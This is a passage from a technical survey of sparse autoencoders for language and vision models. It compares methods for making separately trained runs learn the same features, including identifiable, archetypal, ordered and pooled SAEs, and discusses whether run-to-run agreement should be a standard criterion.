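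Nelson and colleagues found a more modest result for Pythia-160M. The best rotation removed about a third of the mismatch that remained after reordering, and even an arbitrary linear map left more than half of it. A rotation probably explains part of the difference between two networks, but not all of it.

Comparing when latents fire, instead of where their atoms point, avoids the problem. Peng and colleagues did this for Gemini Embedding 2 and Nemotron, whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. With 131,072 latents in each SAE, about 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had at least 0.5. But matching by activation, like matching by angle, can miss differences within small subspaces. If both SAEs cover a rare ring-shaped feature with four atoms at right angles, the largest possible mismatch is a 45-degree rotation between the two sets. Even then, the nearest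 latents correlate at about 0.76 over the whole corpus, so all of them would count as shared.

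## Training rules that make separate runs agree

Instead of aligning two dictionaries after training, researchers can train SAEs under an extra rule that leads every run to the same dictionary. That dictionary may still be wrong, as an example from principal component analysis (PCA) shows. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle and equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot choose axes. If Monday is twice as common as any other day, the variance is 0.55 along the line through Monday and the circle's center and 0.44 across it, so the first axis runs through Monday on every attempt. In a corpus where Friday is the common day, the first axis runs through Friday instead, 26 degrees away. Both results are reproducible, but the model may represent the days identically in both cases.

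### Three obstacles and the identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues, whose definition of agreement appears in the opening section, identify three properties of ordinary SAEs that hinder agreement between runs. They change all three and call the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE).

1. Latents cannot be negative, so a feature with two signs needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Their SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values, signs included.
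2. Atoms that fire together may overlap so much that one activation has several nearly equal codes. They add a penalty on this overlap.
3. An encoder with a single matrix multiplication often misses the best code. Theirs takes five steps, and each step feeds the previous code back in.

The second change aims to satisfy the condition from the section on sums, that the atoms in any two observed supports be nearly perpendicular as a group, to within a tolerance $\delta$. Nelson and colleagues call this the approximate restricted isometry property. The original property covers every possible support, and with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents there are about $10^{96}$, too many to check. The approximate version is enough for comparing codes, because the difference between two codes uses only latents from two observed supports.

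For a set $S$ of unit-length atoms, the penalty works out to

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

which is zero only if all the atoms in $S$ are perpendicular. During training, $S$ holds the $2k$ latents with the largest values for one input, meaning the $k$ that fire and the $k$ that came closest to firing. These are the latents an encoder is most likely to confuse.

The main theorem applies to two runs that both reconstruct every input to within $\epsilon$ and both meet the approximate condition. If the supports and codes are varied enough, a single reordering with sign changes aligns both the dictionaries and the codes, up to errors that vanish as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The proof resembles Peng and colleagues' uniqueness proof, but low error only forces the spans of matching supports to be close, not identical.

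The theorem applies only when errors are very small. With 40 active latents and inputs of length 1, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.007 even if $\delta$ is zero. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.38, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these models, though it still suggests what should help.

### The same dictionary with different codes

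Two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still disagree about which latents are active. Suppose both dictionaries contain the same two atoms, 10 degrees apart, and only one latent may fire. Either atom reconstructs an input halfway between them with an error of 0.09. Small differences between the encoders can then make the runs use different atoms, so their codes share no active latent even though their reconstructions are only 0.17 apart. The impossibility theorem in the section on sums is an extreme case of this.

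Under the isometry condition, if two reconstructions differ by $r$, their codes can differ by at most $r/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. The two close atoms have $\delta=0.985$, so when reconstructions are 0.17 apart, the codes can differ by up to 1.4, and they do. With $\delta=0.2$, the limit would be 0.19.

Nelson and colleagues tested this without the trained encoders by running a search on each learned dictionary, adding one atom at a time to reduce the remaining error. On Pythia, the overlap penalty slightly lowered the similarity between dictionaries, from 0.873 to 0.858, but raised the overlap between the supports the search found, from 0.398 to 0.472. Agreement between codes therefore depends on the angles between atoms as well as on agreement between dictionaries.

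On synthetic data with 4,096 planted directions in 768 dimensions, the full set of changes raised dictionary similarity between runs from 0.606 to 0.999 and support overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. The comparison is unfair to the ordinary TopK SAE, which needed twice its 4,096 non-negative latents because the planted codes took both signs.

The results on real activations are mixed. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

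| SAE | Pythia: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap | DINOv2: squared error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

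On Pythia, signed latents alone gave the best agreement, equivalent to sharing about 31 of 40 active latents instead of 23. The five-step encoder reconstructed best, but its runs shared fewer active latents than those of the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation. The slowest version took about five hours to train, only about an hour longer than TopK. The changes didn't clearly help in practical tests. All versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at recovering known concepts from a few latents, and TopK was best at removing spurious correlations.

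### Atoms built from real activations

Another approach restricts where atoms can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build every atom as a weighted average of activations. They argue that an ordinary training step has two parts. One pulls an atom towards the activations on which it fires, and the other depends on the current dictionary, and so on the random start. Their dictionary is

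$$D = WC+\Lambda ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are fixed reference points, each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a correction of limited length. Using every activation as a reference point would be too expensive, so they use 32,000 cluster centres.

The rule builds atoms from data points, which excludes atoms that point away from the data. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, it raised the average similarity of matched atoms across runs from 0.542 to 0.927, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds atoms from data points, was about as consistent across runs but explained only 55% of the variance.

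The similarity score compares only dictionaries, so it may hide disagreement between codes. The two closest atoms in the archetypal dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. If the combined supports of two inputs include both of these archetypal atoms, $\delta$ is at least 0.973, and the codes can differ widely even if the dictionaries match.

Some of the agreement may also come from the initialization. In the published code, $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at the reference point with the same index. Runs that share their reference points therefore begin with the same dictionary. Clustering the activations separately for each run would show how much of the agreement comes from the restriction itself.

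Fel and colleagues also tested whether the atoms were correct by making collages of four objects and checking whether a single latent could detect each kind of object. The archetypal SAEs were right 94% to 96% of the time and TopK SAEs 81% to 83%. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. But kinds of object are categories, so the test gives little evidence about planes. The evidence for the method also comes from vision models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

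### Latents in a fixed order

Matryoshka SAEs add an ordering. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them as several nested SAEs trained at once. For each size $m$ in a list $\mathcal M$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation alone, which gives the loss

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert h-\sum_{j\le m}a_j(h)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The sizes are either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the aim is for early latents to represent general features and later ones to represent more specific features, which should reduce absorption.

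The parent and child from the absorption table show why it should. The parent appeared alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. Suppose the parent's latent comes first and must reconstruct the activation alone. In the absorbed dictionary, this latent is inactive on the 5%, so the reconstruction misses the whole activation, which has squared length 2. In the intended dictionary, it misses only the child's part, which has squared length 1. With the factor of one half from the L1 loss, the intended dictionary's average reconstruction loss is 0.025 lower, more than eight times the penalty reduction from absorption at $\lambda=0.1$.

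Nesting also introduces a distortion. If the errors with one latent and with both latents count equally, and there is no L1 penalty, the best atom for the parent tilts about 7 degrees towards the child, because this recovers some of the child's contribution when only the first latent is used. Comparing runs would not reveal the tilt, since every well-trained run would have it. The benefit of nesting is also uncertain in practice, since the Matryoshka SAE had the most first-letter absorption in Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison.

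Nesting determines which group a latent belongs to but not its place within the group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee the same features across runs. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes every latent its own group, so that the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on must each reconstruct the input as well as they can. If the atoms are perpendicular and there are no more of them than dimensions, this loss returns the principal components in order of variance, which depend on the corpus.

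For larger dictionaries, the paper states a theorem that the loss recovers the true dictionary, ordered by how often each feature occurs. The theorem assumes that any $2m$ true atoms are linearly independent, where $m$ is the number active at once. With rich enough data, that assumption already determines the dictionary up to order and scale, so the theorem adds only the order, and ambiguity in order is harmless.

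The theorem also cannot hold in general. Suppose three perpendicular features of strength 1 appear two at a time, with all pairs equally common. The best single atom then points equally towards all three, with an error of 0.67, against 1.33 for any true atom. If training gives enough weight to reconstruction from the first latent alone, the best dictionary is not the true one.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the correlation between the orders of matched latents in two runs was almost 0.8. The matched atoms were more alike than a Matryoshka SAE's only among the first thousand or two, and were less alike on average over the whole dictionary. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took more compute.

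Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement on order and direction was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower between collections than within one. When runs on different collections had the same seed, however, the order matched almost perfectly and the atoms had a similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents barely move from their starting values. If so, much of this agreement is due only to the shared starting values.

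### Pooling the latents that recur

The last approach keeps the training objective unchanged and combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collect the atoms of SAEs trained from different seeds, dropping any atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already kept. They estimate how often each remaining atom reappears across the runs. They use the 16,384 most frequent atoms as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

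Pooling several source SAEs removes latents that only one seed produced. The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough. Reweighting the reconstruction error also improved stability, but it reduced the variance explained. Pooling requires several full training runs instead of one.

On a standard benchmark, a single latent's accuracy at detecting known concepts rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Two scores for editing concepts through latents fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

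The brief training also made some latents less reproducible. In one example, all the selected atoms had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the training, and some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction. They claim that stability needs no sacrifice in reconstruction only for this procedure, not for any single training objective.

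### The same rules on a uniform ring

A uniform ring has no preferred axes, so it shows what each rule contributes. The table assumes the ring is the only feature in its plane.

| Rule | What it selects on the ring | What determines the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Signed latents with the overlap penalty | Two perpendicular axes | The seed |
| Atoms built from activations | Any directions in the plane | The reference points, if runs start from them |
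| Ordered latents | A first axis, then one perpendicular to it | The seed |
| Pooling | The atoms of one run | The order of processing |

The overlap penalty favours a compact basis over a tiling, because two perpendicular atoms have no penalty, while three signed atoms 60 degrees apart have a penalty of 0.5. But the penalty stays at zero however the perpendicular pair is rotated, so it doesn't determine the pair's orientation. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't cover a ring captured by two atoms.

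The weighted averages of points on a ring fill the disc inside it, so requiring atoms to be weighted averages of activations does not rule out any direction in the ring's plane. Clustering places its centres around the ring at angles that depend on its random initialization.

Ordering the latents does not favor any angle for the first signed atom, because the atom leaves half the squared length unexplained at every angle. Uneven frequencies among the points would break this tie, as they do for principal components.

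Pooling gives the most misleading result. Suppose each run covers the ring with four atoms 90 degrees apart, rotated by a random angle. As the section on seeds explained, such atoms all match under the 0.7 threshold, whatever the angle. The procedure therefore drops all the atoms from later runs as duplicates and counts the first run's atoms as having reappeared every time. An arbitrary set of axes enters the final dictionary with a perfect reproducibility score. Pooling would also thin out finer tilings, for example by reducing eight evenly spaced atoms to three or four.

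### Should agreement be a requirement?

Song and colleagues argue that the field should treat agreement between runs as an essential criterion for SAEs and report it routinely. If features change with the seed, other researchers cannot replicate an explanation built on them, and someone has to relabel the latents after each run. Agreement also lends some credibility to features from an SAE trained on private data, which outsiders can't inspect. Steering a model through one latent, or deleting a concept by removing one, assumes that the latent is a well-defined object.

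Song and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs for Pythia-160M and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's written explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. They answer the objection that agreement between runs is unattainable by pointing to the high similarity of their own TopK SAEs. Others worry that a focus on stable latents distracts from studying circuits, the larger mechanisms that latents form together. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change from run to run.

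They also give a theoretical reason to expect separately trained TopK SAEs to agree. The argument requires zero error and an encoder that recovers every sparse code from its own reconstruction. Its theorem uses a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ inputs for $n$ latents with $k$ active. For their toy model, with 16 latents and three active, that is 940,800 inputs, and they used 50,000. The toy SAEs still recovered the planted features well, with a similarity of 0.97, so a set that large is probably far from necessary. The argument would not help with rings, for the same reason that the theorem of Peng and colleagues does not.

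Training SAEs to agree can make an arbitrary basis look like a discovery. If every laboratory's SAE had an axis through Monday, someone might label it "start of the week" and look for the circuit that uses it, even though the axis came from word counts. If the axis had varied between runs, researchers would have had a reason to doubt it.

In the synthetic test of Wang and colleagues, ordinary TopK SAEs were more similar to one another (0.572 on average) than to the planted features (0.479). Agreement between these runs was therefore not a lower bound on how well they recovered the truth, although Song and colleagues treat it as a practical one. The bound did hold for the ordered SAEs, which had a similarity of 0.664 to one another and 0.814 to the planted features.

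A strict agreement score penalises two SAEs that find the same plane with different axes, and the easiest way to raise the score is to add an arbitrary rule for choosing axes. A score based on agreement between subspaces, which Song and colleagues list as a topic for future work, would avoid this incentive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds while describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true features.

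Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum" and don't claim that their SAEs recover the true features, which is a more modest position than either side of this dispute takes. A more demanding check would vary the text and the starting dictionary along with the seed. If an axis came from word counts in the text or from a shared starting dictionary, it would change when that source changed. Agreement fell in the comparison between the Pile and Dolma, which is an early version of this test.
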